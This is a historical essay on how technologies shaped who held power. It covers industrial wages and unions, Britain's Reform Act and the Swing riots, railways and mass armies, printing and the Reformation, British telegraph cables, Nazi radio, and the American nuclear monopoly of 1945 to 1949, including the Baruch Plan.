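The first condition can fail even when a technology is very productive. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day. New looms raise output to 300 yards but need only three people to watch them. Each remaining worker now produces ten times as much, but an extra worker would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer higher wages to attract one. Wages are more likely to rise when inventions also create new tasks. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives telephone operators and machine technicians as examples. According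 to Acemoglu and Johnson, such tasks became widespread after 1850, as railways and heavy industry grew and new methods from America made less skilled workers more productive.

They also hold that people chose which machines to build and how to use them. Cotton spinners complained in 1780 that the small spinning jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" while the patented machines were "generally in the Hands of the Rich". A jenny fitted into a cottage, but the larger machines stood in factories, where the owner decided who could use them and for how long. The claim that people chose which machines to build is hard to test, since nobody can observe what inventors might have built under other laws.

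On the second condition, Acemoglu told Viswanath in *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People* that British workers gained so little partly because the government banned and prosecuted unions and the country was far from democratic. This explanation doesn't fit the timing of wage growth well. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves report wide agreement that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. Parliament had lifted the outright ban on unions in 1824, but it gave them secure legal status only in 1871, and few working men could vote before 1867. Allen's model reproduces the turning point in wages with no change in workers' power, but he fit it to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, so only its path between those years tests it.

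The new tasks may also have appeared early. Crafts cites estimates that the lower middle class grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

Politics explains hours and working conditions better. Parliament restricted child labour in textile mills in 1833, and in 1847 it limited the working day of women and teenagers there to ten hours. The workers who campaigned for these laws could not vote, but landowners in Parliament helped them, some of whom resented the manufacturers' campaign for cheap imported grain.

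Large factories eventually gave workers bargaining power that cottage weavers had lacked, because a few thousand people could stop a whole company by stopping the right plant. On 30 December 1936, workers began a sit-down strike at General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, and after 44 days the company recognised their union. The governor had sent troops but refused to use them to clear the buildings. Congress had guaranteed the right to organise in 1935, and American union membership rose from about 3 million in 1933 to about 14 million in 1945. Full employment during the war also contributed to the rise. Car companies had run factories for decades before then without having to deal with unions, which suggests that the machinery alone did not determine who had power over it.

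### Why elites extended the vote

People who already had the vote had to agree before anyone else could get it. In 2000 Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson proposed that elites agreed in order to prevent revolution. An elite can offer the poor lower taxes or higher wages instead, but these are easier to take back than the vote once the threat has passed.

Suppose workers can organise a revolt in only one year out of ten, and a successful revolt would be worth 5 a year to each of them. The elite offers each worker 8 a year not to revolt. Workers expect the elite to pay only in years when a revolt is possible, so the offer is worth an average of 0.8 a year, and they revolt. If the elite instead gives them the vote, they can secure the 8 every year through elections and have no reason to revolt.

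Oddly, this means the elite doesn't need to share the vote if workers can threaten revolt almost every year. It has to keep paying them, so they can believe its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance in the 1880s but remained undemocratic. German men could elect a national parliament from 1871, but that parliament could not dismiss the government.

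Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested the theory on Britain's Reform Act of 1832. The act gave seats to industrial cities and the vote to middle-class householders, raising the electorate from 2–3% of England's population to 4–6%. In the months before the election that decided whether it passed, farm labourers rose up across the English countryside in the Swing riots. Crafts cites evidence that they were reacting to threshing machines, which had wiped out their winter earnings. The riots are therefore a rare case in which historians can trace a link from a new machine to a change in the constitution.

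Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They found that between the elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831, the reforming parties, the Whigs and Radicals, gained more seats where there had been more riots. The riots account for about half of the reformers' gains in their simplest estimate, and for all of them when other methods are used. The riots do not predict the 1830 result, so they had not simply broken out in places that already favoured reform.

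The riots could still have broken out in places that were turning towards reform for another reason. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used the travel time from Sevenoaks, in Kent, where the riots began, because the unrest spread along the roads. This method fails if arguments for reform travelled along the same roads.

The labourers did not gain the vote in 1832. At most, the threat they posed persuaded landowners and tenant farmers to share power with the middle class. That is still consistent with the stated aim of the prime minister, Earl Grey, who wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

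Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, later examined the House of Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the bill survived by 302 votes to 301. Petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members of Parliament more than violence did. Riots in towns had some effect, and riots in the countryside had none. Both studies may be right, because voters lived near the rural riots and most members did not. Aidt and Franck calculate that peaceful agitation, urban violence and members' own political interests mattered enough to change the two votes needed to defeat the bill, though almost any influence would have been decisive with such a thin majority.

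The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the elite could gain from a wider vote even without a threat. In a town with ten voters and a budget of 100, for example, one candidate might offer a sewer that costs the whole budget and is worth 12 to each resident. His rival promises the money to six voters, who would get almost 17 each, and wins by six votes to four. Over many elections, each voter gets an average of 10 from such favours, which is less than the sewer is worth. If a hundred people can vote, the same money gives a bare majority less than 2 each, so the sewer wins and the original ten voters are better off too. British towns did spend more on water and sanitation later in the century, though cholera gave them a reason to do so regardless of who could vote.

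The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels emphasise competition between old and new elites. Manufacturers were getting rich in a state run by landowners, and they wanted representation to protect their wealth. Crafts's estimates of income shares fit this account well. Profits had overtaken land rents by 1800, yet until 1832 Manchester and Birmingham had no members of Parliament.

Competition between elites best explains who received the vote in 1832, and unrest helps to explain why landowners gave way when they did. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe. Party rivalry mattered more in 1867, when a Conservative government competing with the Liberals roughly doubled the British electorate, although there had also been large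 demonstrations. The next great expansion came in 1918, from about 8 million voters to 21 million, at the end of a war in which Britain had conscripted many men who could not vote.

### Railways and mass armies

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that inequality tends to fall as the military participation ratio, the share of the population that serves in the military, rises. A ruler who fights with a few thousand armoured horsemen can ignore what his peasants want, but if he needs them as soldiers, he has to offer them something, and he has also taught them to use weapons.

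In France the share of the population in the army more than tripled between the Revolution and the First World War. The revolutionary government had about 750,000 soldiers in 1794, or 2.7% of the population. In August 1914 France called up about 3.7 million, more than 9%. Armies of that size were very hard to feed before railways, because horses pulling supply carts eat part of what they carry and an army that stays in one place soon exhausts the local farms. In 1870 Prussia and its German allies sent 462,000 men to the French frontier by rail in 18 days.

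Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected data on the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 for *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They found that armies grew significantly as railways spread. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with creating the mass army, made little difference to the level of mobilisation in their data. Armies shrank again in the late twentieth century, which they attribute to accurate long-range weapons that made large numbers of soldiers less useful.

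Four centuries of data make it easier to separate the effects of railways from those of the French Revolution, which came a generation earlier. The effects of railways are harder to separate from those of the factories, schools and growing populations that accompanied them, and some governments built lines because they already planned to move large armies. The thirteen powers also copied each other's armies, so they are not thirteen independent cases. Railways made mass armies possible, but states that had railways did not have to raise one. Britain, for example, had a dense network by 1850 but relied on volunteers until 1916.

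### Conscription and taxes on the rich

Scheve and Stasavage connect mass armies to high taxes on the rich. When a government conscripts young men and leaves business owners at home to profit from war orders, they argue, people demand that it conscript wealth too. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. In Britain it rose from about 8% before the First World War to over 50% by its end. Rates rose much less in countries that stayed neutral. In a 2012 study of inheritance taxes in 19 countries over two centuries, Scheve and Stasavage found that wars of mass mobilisation raised the top rates, while extending the vote had little effect.

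But governments at war also badly need money, and the rich have most of it. Britain's wars against Napoleon provide a partial check, because they were extremely expensive but the army was much smaller than in 1914–1918. The income tax Britain introduced in 1799 took a flat 10% of all higher incomes, and Parliament abolished it soon after the fighting ended. This fits the argument about conscription, but very few Britons could vote then, so the low rate may have had more to do with who sat in Parliament.

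Most of the evidence comes from two world wars, which many rich countries fought at the same time and paid for in similar ways. The wars clearly brought much higher taxes on the rich. Politicians at the time defended those taxes as a fair return for conscription, which supports Scheve and Stasavage's explanation, but the evidence cannot show how much of the increase would have happened anyway to pay for the wars.

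### Mass mobilisation without political rights

Governments often relied on people without giving them political rights. The British law of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 but only to women over 30, most of whom also had to meet a property test. Many of the women who had made munitions were too young to qualify. India supplied more than a million soldiers to Britain in the First World War but remained a colony until 1947. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, but southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s.

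Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union are a harder test of Andreski's rule, because they mobilised so many of their own citizens. About 17 million men served in the German armed forces in the Second World War, and about 34 million people served in the Soviet forces. Neither country allowed free elections or independent unions. The Soviet constitution of 1936 gave nearly every adult an equal vote, but each ballot offered a single approved candidate.

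Andreski's theory partly allows for this. He treated subordination, or how much control commanders have over their soldiers, separately from the number of people who serve. Both dictatorships had very large numbers of people serving and tight control over them. German military courts executed 48 soldiers in the First World War and at least 15,000 in the Second. Soviet military courts sentenced more than 150,000 soldiers to death. Informers and secret police made it dangerous even to discuss resistance, and propaganda persuaded many people that they were fighting for their own cause.

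Even with repression, the Nazi leaders had to consider what workers wanted. They believed that Germany had lost the First World War because of a collapse at home, and they feared another. In September 1939 they abolished extra pay for overtime and night work. The historian Tim Mason found that workers responded with absences and slow work, and the government restored the payments within a few months. Workers had enough leverage to win back the extra pay but not to gain any say in the war. The government also made itself less dependent on German workers by bringing in foreigners, mostly by force. By August 1944 about 7.6 million foreign workers and prisoners of war were working in the German economy, roughly a quarter of the workforce.

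Soviet soldiers had a further reason to keep fighting for a government that gave them no rights. About 3 million Soviet prisoners of war died in German captivity, so soldiers who considered surrendering had nowhere better to go, like the villagers in Carneiro's narrow valleys.

Mass armies have also brought rulers down. In March 1917 soldiers in the Russian capital refused to keep firing on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. A mutiny that began among German sailors in November 1918 ended the monarchy in less than two weeks. The outcome depended on which groups were organised. In Germany, parties and unions with decades of experience took charge and held elections. Russia's parties and unions were much weaker, and the Bolsheviks closed the elected assembly in January 1918 after a single meeting.

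Soldiers and workers therefore seem to gain lasting political power from rulers' dependence on them only if they can refuse together to fight or work and have organisations of their own. Hitler's government destroyed the German unions in May 1933 and banned all other parties by July, two years before it reintroduced conscription. In the Soviet Union, many peasants hoped that victory would end collective farming. But in September 1946 the government began taking back land that they had farmed for themselves during the war, and it continued to collect and export grain through a famine that killed at least a million people.

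## Printing, telegraph cables and radio, 1450 to 1945

Hitler's government took over German radio before it destroyed the unions in May 1933. Radio in a dictatorship resembles writing in early Mesopotamia, which officials had largely to themselves for more than a thousand years. Printing is the usual counterexample, because it helped people defy the Catholic Church, then the most powerful institution in Europe. The difference depends on who could afford to send messages in each medium, who could be stopped from sending them, and who could listen in.

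### Presses and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?* puts the number of volumes printed at about 20 million in the first fifty years and almost 200 million in the next century.

Starting a printing business was expensive. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, calculates that a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, so most printers needed a financial backer. But the trade was new, and neither guilds nor governments restricted entry at first. The main barrier was knowledge. Good type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and Gutenberg's former apprentices carried the secret from city to city.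 The first known printed instructions did not appear until 1540.

Dittmar found that cities with a press by 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more over the next century than cities without one, although they had not grown significantly faster before. Since printers might have chosen cities with good prospects, he used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early because the people who knew the secret of printing started there. This method gives a much larger advantage of 78 points. When he repeated the test with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, he found no significant effect.

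The larger estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point to more than 200. Dittmar also reports no significant link between distance from Mainz and growth in the century before 1500. But his estimate for that century is larger, though less certain, than his estimate for the century after, so cities near Mainz may already have had an advantage. An earlier version of the test suggested the opposite.

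Ports with early presses gained most, although Dittmar's comparison included only 16 of them. In cities without a port, the advantage was small and statistically insignificant. Printers sold hundreds of different manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts, and these skills were most valuable where trade was cheap. This fits the claim by 80,000 Hours that printing helped city merchants, but it doesn't show whether printing weakened the church.

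### Presses and the Reformation

Martin Luther began his public attack on church practices in 1517. Rubin (2014) estimates in *Printing and Protestants* that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The estimate relies on each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg developed his press. But Mainz lay in the Holy Roman Empire, where the emperor was weak and many cities governed themselves, while most distant cities were under stronger kings. Distance from Mainz may therefore partly measure how free a city was to change its religion.

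Competition between printers also seems to have mattered. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a reposted research summary, compares more than 190 towns in central Europe. Towns with more printing firms on the eve of the Reformation later produced more Protestant works, even after accounting for the amount and subjects of their earlier printing. A bishop or town council could put pressure on a single printer more easily than on several rivals.

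Censorship often failed because a book banned in one place could be printed in another. In 1521 the emperor Charles V ordered his subjects to burn Luther's books, but Luther's own ruler, the elector of Saxony, protected him, and printers in Wittenberg carried on. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, so printers in other cities usually reprinted a popular work instead of importing it. A censor had to stop every copy at the border, because a printer needed only one to produce a new edition. When William Tyndale could not publish his English New Testament in England, he had it printed in Germany, and merchants smuggled copies home. Censorship worked better in Spain, where one government controlled the printers and the ports.

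Printing helped to break the pope's hold on northern Europe, but princes gained more from this than ordinary people did. Protestant princes took over church land and the appointment of clergy, and a settlement of 1555 let most rulers in the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their subjects. German peasants also used the press, and in 1525 they circulated printed demands for lower dues and the right to choose their own pastors. But the princes still controlled the armies, which killed tens of thousands of peasants.

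Printed propaganda also contributed to a century of religious wars. During the Thirty Years War (1618 to 1648), the output of German presses fell by about 80%. Dittmar thinks the wars may have cancelled out the economic benefits of printing in Germany and the Netherlands, where cities with early presses grew slowly in the long run.

### The Ottoman case

Jewish refugees from Spain printed Hebrew books in Constantinople in the 1490s, but no Muslim ran a press for books in Turkish there until Ibrahim Müteferrika got the sultan's permission in 1727. According to the traditional account, Sultan Bayezid II banned Muslims from printing in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Since one sultan ruled from Hungary to Egypt, a printer he refused had no other ruler nearby to turn to.

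In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz questions whether the ban existed. She points out that nobody has produced the original decrees and traces the story to later European writers. Other historians emphasise weak demand. Readers valued handwritten books, many scribes made a living from copying them, and Müteferrika left a large unsold stock when he died. A third explanation, which Rubin developed with the economists Metin Coşgel and Thomas Miceli, is that sultans depended on religious scholars to legitimise their rule and did not want to undermine the scholars' control of learning.

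We don't know what caused the long delay. If few people wanted printed books, we can learn little about censorship from the Ottoman case. The case does suggest that a sultan had more power than any European ruler to keep printing out of a large region, whether or not he needed to use it.

### Britain's telegraph cables

Governments could control a submarine telegraph cable much more easily than a printing press. The cable came ashore at a known place, where clerks handled every message, and only a few companies could lay or repair one. Telegrams were also expensive. In the 1890s, sending one across the Atlantic cost about a shilling a word, so twenty words cost more than an English farm labourer earned in a week.

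Cowan's *The Story of Cable and Wireless* describes how the British Colonial Office worked with John Pender's private telegraph companies between 1860 and 1900. Their cables ran through the Mediterranean and the Red Sea to Bombay, and then on to Singapore, China and Australia. The government also wanted a network that no foreign power could interrupt. Amusing Planet's *All Red Line* (2026) explains that its cables were to touch only British territory or pass through British-controlled waters, and that the network was named after the red used for the empire on maps. Britain had largely completed it by 1902, when a cable paid for by the governments concerned crossed the Pacific from Canada to Australia and New Zealand.

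The cables formed a ring around the world, so operators could send a message the opposite way if one section failed. According to *The British Empire's Resilient Subsea Telegraph Network* (2025), several cables also connected any two main points, and the British military believed that no enemy could cut enough of them to isolate one of those points. Britain could also repair damage faster than anyone else. Bruton's *All-Red Line* (2015) reports that British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships in 1896 and had owned two thirds of its cables in 1892.

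Britain went to war with Germany late on 4 August 1914. According to GoCertify's *War and 'Censorship'*, a coded telegram reached Dover at midnight and the cable ship *Alert* left within an hour. By morning its crew had cut Germany's cables through the English Channel to Spain, the Azores and the Americas. Bruton says Britain soon cut German cables elsewhere, while its own service continued almost without a break. When a German landing party raided the station in the Cocos Islands that November, one of the cables it cut was a dummy the staff had made.

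### The Zimmermann telegram

Without cables of its own, Germany had to send messages overseas by radio, which anyone could pick up, or over the cables of neutral countries, many of which ran through Britain. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war, and promised to support Mexico in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. He sent the offer to his ambassador in Washington over an American diplomatic line, which President Wilson had let Germany use for peace talks. The line passed through London, and British codebreakers copied the message.

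Britain could not publish the Zimmermann telegram, Germany's offer of an alliance to Mexico, without revealing that it was reading American diplomatic traffic. Its agents therefore obtained a second copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City, to which the German ambassador in Washington had forwarded the message in an older code. American newspapers printed the text on 1 March 1917, Zimmermann admitted two days later that it was genuine, and Congress declared war on 6 April.

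The Zimmermann telegram was probably not the main reason the United States entered the war. Germany had resumed unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February 1917, and its submarines sank several American ships in March. In *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2012), the historian Thomas Boghardt argues that the message changed American opinion less than earlier writers believed. Still, Britain could embarrass Germany at a critical time because Germany had no secure way to send the message.

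Other countries had already begun to escape this dependence. When Britain restricted coded telegrams through Aden during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, France and Germany decided to lay more cables of their own. American companies also laid cables, and by 1923 the British share of the world's cables had fallen to 42.7%. Radio hurt the British cable business more than these rival cables did. In 1926 the Marconi company opened a short-wave service that reached the dominions more cheaply than the cables could, and the cable companies lost so much business that the government arranged a merger with Marconi in 1929.

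An enemy could not cut a radio link as it could a telegraph cable, but it could listen with a receiver. In August 1914 Russian commanders in East Prussia sent some uncoded orders by radio. German officers read them, which helped the Germans destroy a Russian army at Tannenberg. Secure communication came to depend more on good codes and less on owning the cables.

### German radio before and after January 1933

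Radio was cheap to listen to, but only a few organisations could broadcast. In Germany the post office owned the transmitters, and by 1932 over four million households paid two marks a month for a licence. The Weimar Republic, Germany's democratic government at the time, supervised political content. It kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air until mid-1932, while broadcasting news programmes that supported the government.

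Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, tested how these broadcasts affected voters. They relied on differences in signal strength rather than radio ownership, because radio owners tended to be richer and to live in cities, where the Nazis were weaker anyway. They calculated signal strength from each transmitter's position and power and the land between it and the listeners.

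Suppose two similar towns are 80 kilometres from a transmitter, and a ridge weakens the signal to one of them. Fewer people in that town will buy a radio. If the ridge doesn't affect politics in any other way, radio probably explains any difference in how the towns' votes change. Real transmitters stood near large cities, so Adena and colleagues also had to adjust for differences in population, occupation, religion and earlier votes. These adjustments can miss other differences, such as better roads or more newspapers in places with a strong signal.

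While the Weimar government controlled radio news, Nazi support grew more slowly in places that could receive broadcasts. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and radio stations began to broadcast his campaign speeches. In the election of 5 March, five weeks later, radio helped the Nazis and cancelled its earlier effect. This reversal is the most convincing part of the study, because a fixed difference between places with good and bad reception would have pushed votes in the same direction throughout.

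But the study compares places with each other, so it cannot measure how much radio contributed to the national result. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 33.1% in November 1932 to 43.9% in March 1933, while the police arrested thousands of Communists and Nazi stormtroopers attacked opponents. Government news also had not stopped the Nazis from becoming the largest party in July 1932.

Radio continued to help the Nazis after the election. In places with better reception, more people joined the party, and later there were more anti-Semitic acts and more denunciations of Jews to the authorities. The effect depended on what listeners already believed. Radio propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had a long history, and it reduced support for the Nazi message where anti-Semitism had historically been weak.

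### Control of the bottleneck

Hitler inherited this system. In 1932 Franz von Papen's government had removed private shareholders from German broadcasting and tightened state control, so Hitler could take over every station by replacing the people in charge. When a democracy centralises a medium to keep extremists out, extremists who later win office can take control of it.

In the United States, the technology was much the same, but private companies ran competing stations and no official could replace the management of every one. Radio had a different effect there. The economist David Strömberg found in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (2004) that American counties with more radio listeners received more relief money during the 1930s. He attributes this to informed voters, who could reward or punish the politicians who distributed the money.

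The bottleneck of a medium is something every message depends on, such as a transmitter or a cable station. The history of printing, cables and radio suggests that a medium spreads power when many independent people control its bottleneck and concentrates power when one government does. In the first decades of printing, the bottleneck was the skill of casting type, and the craftsmen who had it would work for almost anyone with money. An observer in 1930 could not have used this rule to predict who would soon control German radio. Control over what people hear also does not guarantee control over what they think, since Nazi propaganda backfired in some towns.

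The Nazi government also had to control receivers. From 1933 it had promoted a cheap radio called the People's Receiver, and by the start of the war most German households owned a radio. In September 1939 it made listening to foreign stations a crime, with the death penalty for spreading some kinds of news from them. But it had no control over transmitters in Britain, as it did over every transmitter in Germany, and many Germans listened to the BBC despite the ban.

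## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. It tested the first on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan, at Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The years of American monopoly are the closest historical test of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. During those years the United States did not disarm the Soviet Union or take control of the world, and Soviet power in eastern Europe grew.

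### A small arsenal

Few Americans knew how many bombs their country had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, complained about this in a 1949 speech described in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). He asked whether the number was five, fifty or five hundred, and said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer.

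The government has since released the figures. The American numbers below come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, and the Soviet numbers come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table reposted by CNDP, an Indian disarmament group.

| End of year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 |
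| 1950 | 369 | 5 |

Some histories give lower numbers. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, count 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Those figures match official mid-year counts, while NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* shows that the higher numbers are year-end counts. The arsenal was growing so quickly that the different dates explain most of the gap.

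The bombs were also far from ready to use. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, struggled after the war to keep enough of the project running to produce more uranium and plutonium, and that technical trouble threatened for a time to close part of the plutonium works. When President Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, a witness recalled that he "looked grim and gray". The United States probably had parts for seven bombs at the time, and none was fully assembled.

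The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one atomic bomb. At that rate, a single team would have taken over three months to prepare the 50 bombs the United States had in mid-1948. Only about thirty bombers, all from one unit in New Mexico, could carry them, and those aircraft needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets and return.

### What the bombs could have done

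American planners estimated that they would need about 400 atomic bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but the United States did not have that many until after its monopoly ended. The planners also found it extremely hard to choose targets, because they knew so little about where Soviet industry was. Soviet nuclear plants were widely scattered, and the Americans had not located most of them.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed the air force's plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet government surrender or to prevent its army from overrunning western Europe. The Soviet Union had recently won a war with Germany despite losing about 27 million people.

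The United States might have been able to destroy Moscow, but it could not have protected Western Europe from a Soviet invasion in response. After demobilisation the Soviet army kept about 175 divisions, though many were well below full strength. Zaidi and Dafoe put Western forces on the continent at roughly 775,000 soldiers, including the occupation troops in Germany and Austria. American planners expected that if war broke out, Soviet troops would occupy much of Europe for at least a year.

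### Proposals for preventive war

Some people, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted to attack anyway, before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Joseph and Stewart Alsop argued for preventive war in their newspaper columns. In 1947 the political writer James Burnham proposed undermining the Soviet state from within and, if that failed, bombing its military targets. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy or lose its nuclear plants to American bombs.

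The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, also considered using the monopoly this way. He thought that if both America and the Soviet Union had the bomb, they would sooner or later fight a war far worse than either world war. One person who heard him speak recalled him concluding that America should launch a nuclear attack first. But he usually proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. In a 1959 interview, when he was leading Britain's campaign for nuclear disarmament, he said that he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

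Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950, calling it a weapon of dictators. Zaidi and Dafoe find several reasons why his government had not attempted one before then. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. Many officials thought that a surprise attack would violate American principles, and that alliances and economic aid would be enough to contain Soviet expansion. Most military leaders believed that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a war. Even a limited strike on its nuclear plants would probably have started a general war, with millions of Soviet deaths and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that they have no clear source for these casualty estimates, but Harmon's report suggests that the estimate of Soviet deaths is about right.

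American officials also wrongly believed that the monopoly would last into the 1950s, which made exploiting it seem less urgent. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a strike could have become a realistic option if those officials had known how far the Soviet project had advanced and where its plants were. If so, what looks like restraint was partly the result of poor intelligence about the Soviet project.

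### Diplomacy and the Berlin blockade

The monopoly was disappointing as a diplomatic tool. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet government easier to deal with. When it did not, he turned to cooperation in late 1945. The monopoly also did not stop Communists from taking full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

The most direct test came in Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany and was divided into sectors among the wartime allies. On 24 June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to the city's western sectors, where more than two million people lived. Stalin imposed this blockade even though the United States had about 50 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

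In July the United States sent about 60 B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to bases in Britain. Newspapers reported the move as an atomic threat, but none of these aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. That month Truman refused to transfer the bombs from civilian to military custody, and told his advisers that a weapon that killed women and children on this scale was not an ordinary military one. But in September he said he would order an atomic attack if he had to.

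Meanwhile American and British aircraft flew in about 2.3 million tons of food, coal and other supplies, and Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949. Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but did not set out to shoot them down. Fear of the bomb may explain this caution, but it could also reflect a wish to avoid any war so soon after the last one. The United States was cautious too, and Truman rejected a proposal to force a road convoy through to Berlin. The monopoly did not prevent the blockade, which the airlift defeated with ordinary cargo planes. At most, the bomb helped to keep the dispute from becoming a war.

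### Plans to give the monopoly up

Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb had expected a monopoly to lead to an arms race. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project before using the bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) says that Bohr convinced Roosevelt. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Bohr only thought he had, and that Roosevelt came away regarding him as a possible security risk. The second account fits what happened that September, when Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the bomb secret and to have Bohr investigated.

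After Hiroshima the idea gained official support. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime science, proposed carrying it out in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then open their facilities to inspectors, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

The State Department then asked a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, for a detailed plan. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who supervised the work, concluded that inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners intended. The report therefore proposed that an international authority own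 all uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. If a country built such a plant itself, that alone would be a violation, whatever it claimed the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and altered it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counterproposal five days later.

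| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | An international authority owns them | Private companies may run them under inspection or licence | States keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end | The United States gives them up at the end | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |
| Violations | Plants in several countries preserve a balance | Swift punishment, with no veto | National courts punish offenders; the Security Council veto remains |

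Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, and that the plan required it to reveal both before the United States would decide whether to continue. The United States could have stopped after the survey, keeping its bombs and knowing more about which Soviet sites to target. The Soviet plan, by contrast, would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could verify that others were not building bombs.

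In the last days of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention effectively ended the plan, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Talks continued until 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Why international control failed

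Zaidi and Dafoe argue that several causes were each strong enough to defeat the plans for international control of atomic energy. The hardest to remove was a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors could have reassured Washington only if they could travel anywhere in the Soviet Union and look inside its factories. But the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, could have used their findings to choose targets. Stalin also had reason to refuse because his government depended on keeping foreigners out and its own citizens uninformed.

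Neither government wanted an agreement enough to accept such risks. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American leaders thought the bomb was their only defence against the Soviet army, and they worried too little about an arms race because they expected to lead it. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

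The American side was also badly organised. Baruch made the veto his main issue, although it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe do not think better negotiators would have succeeded. They suggest success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position in the world.

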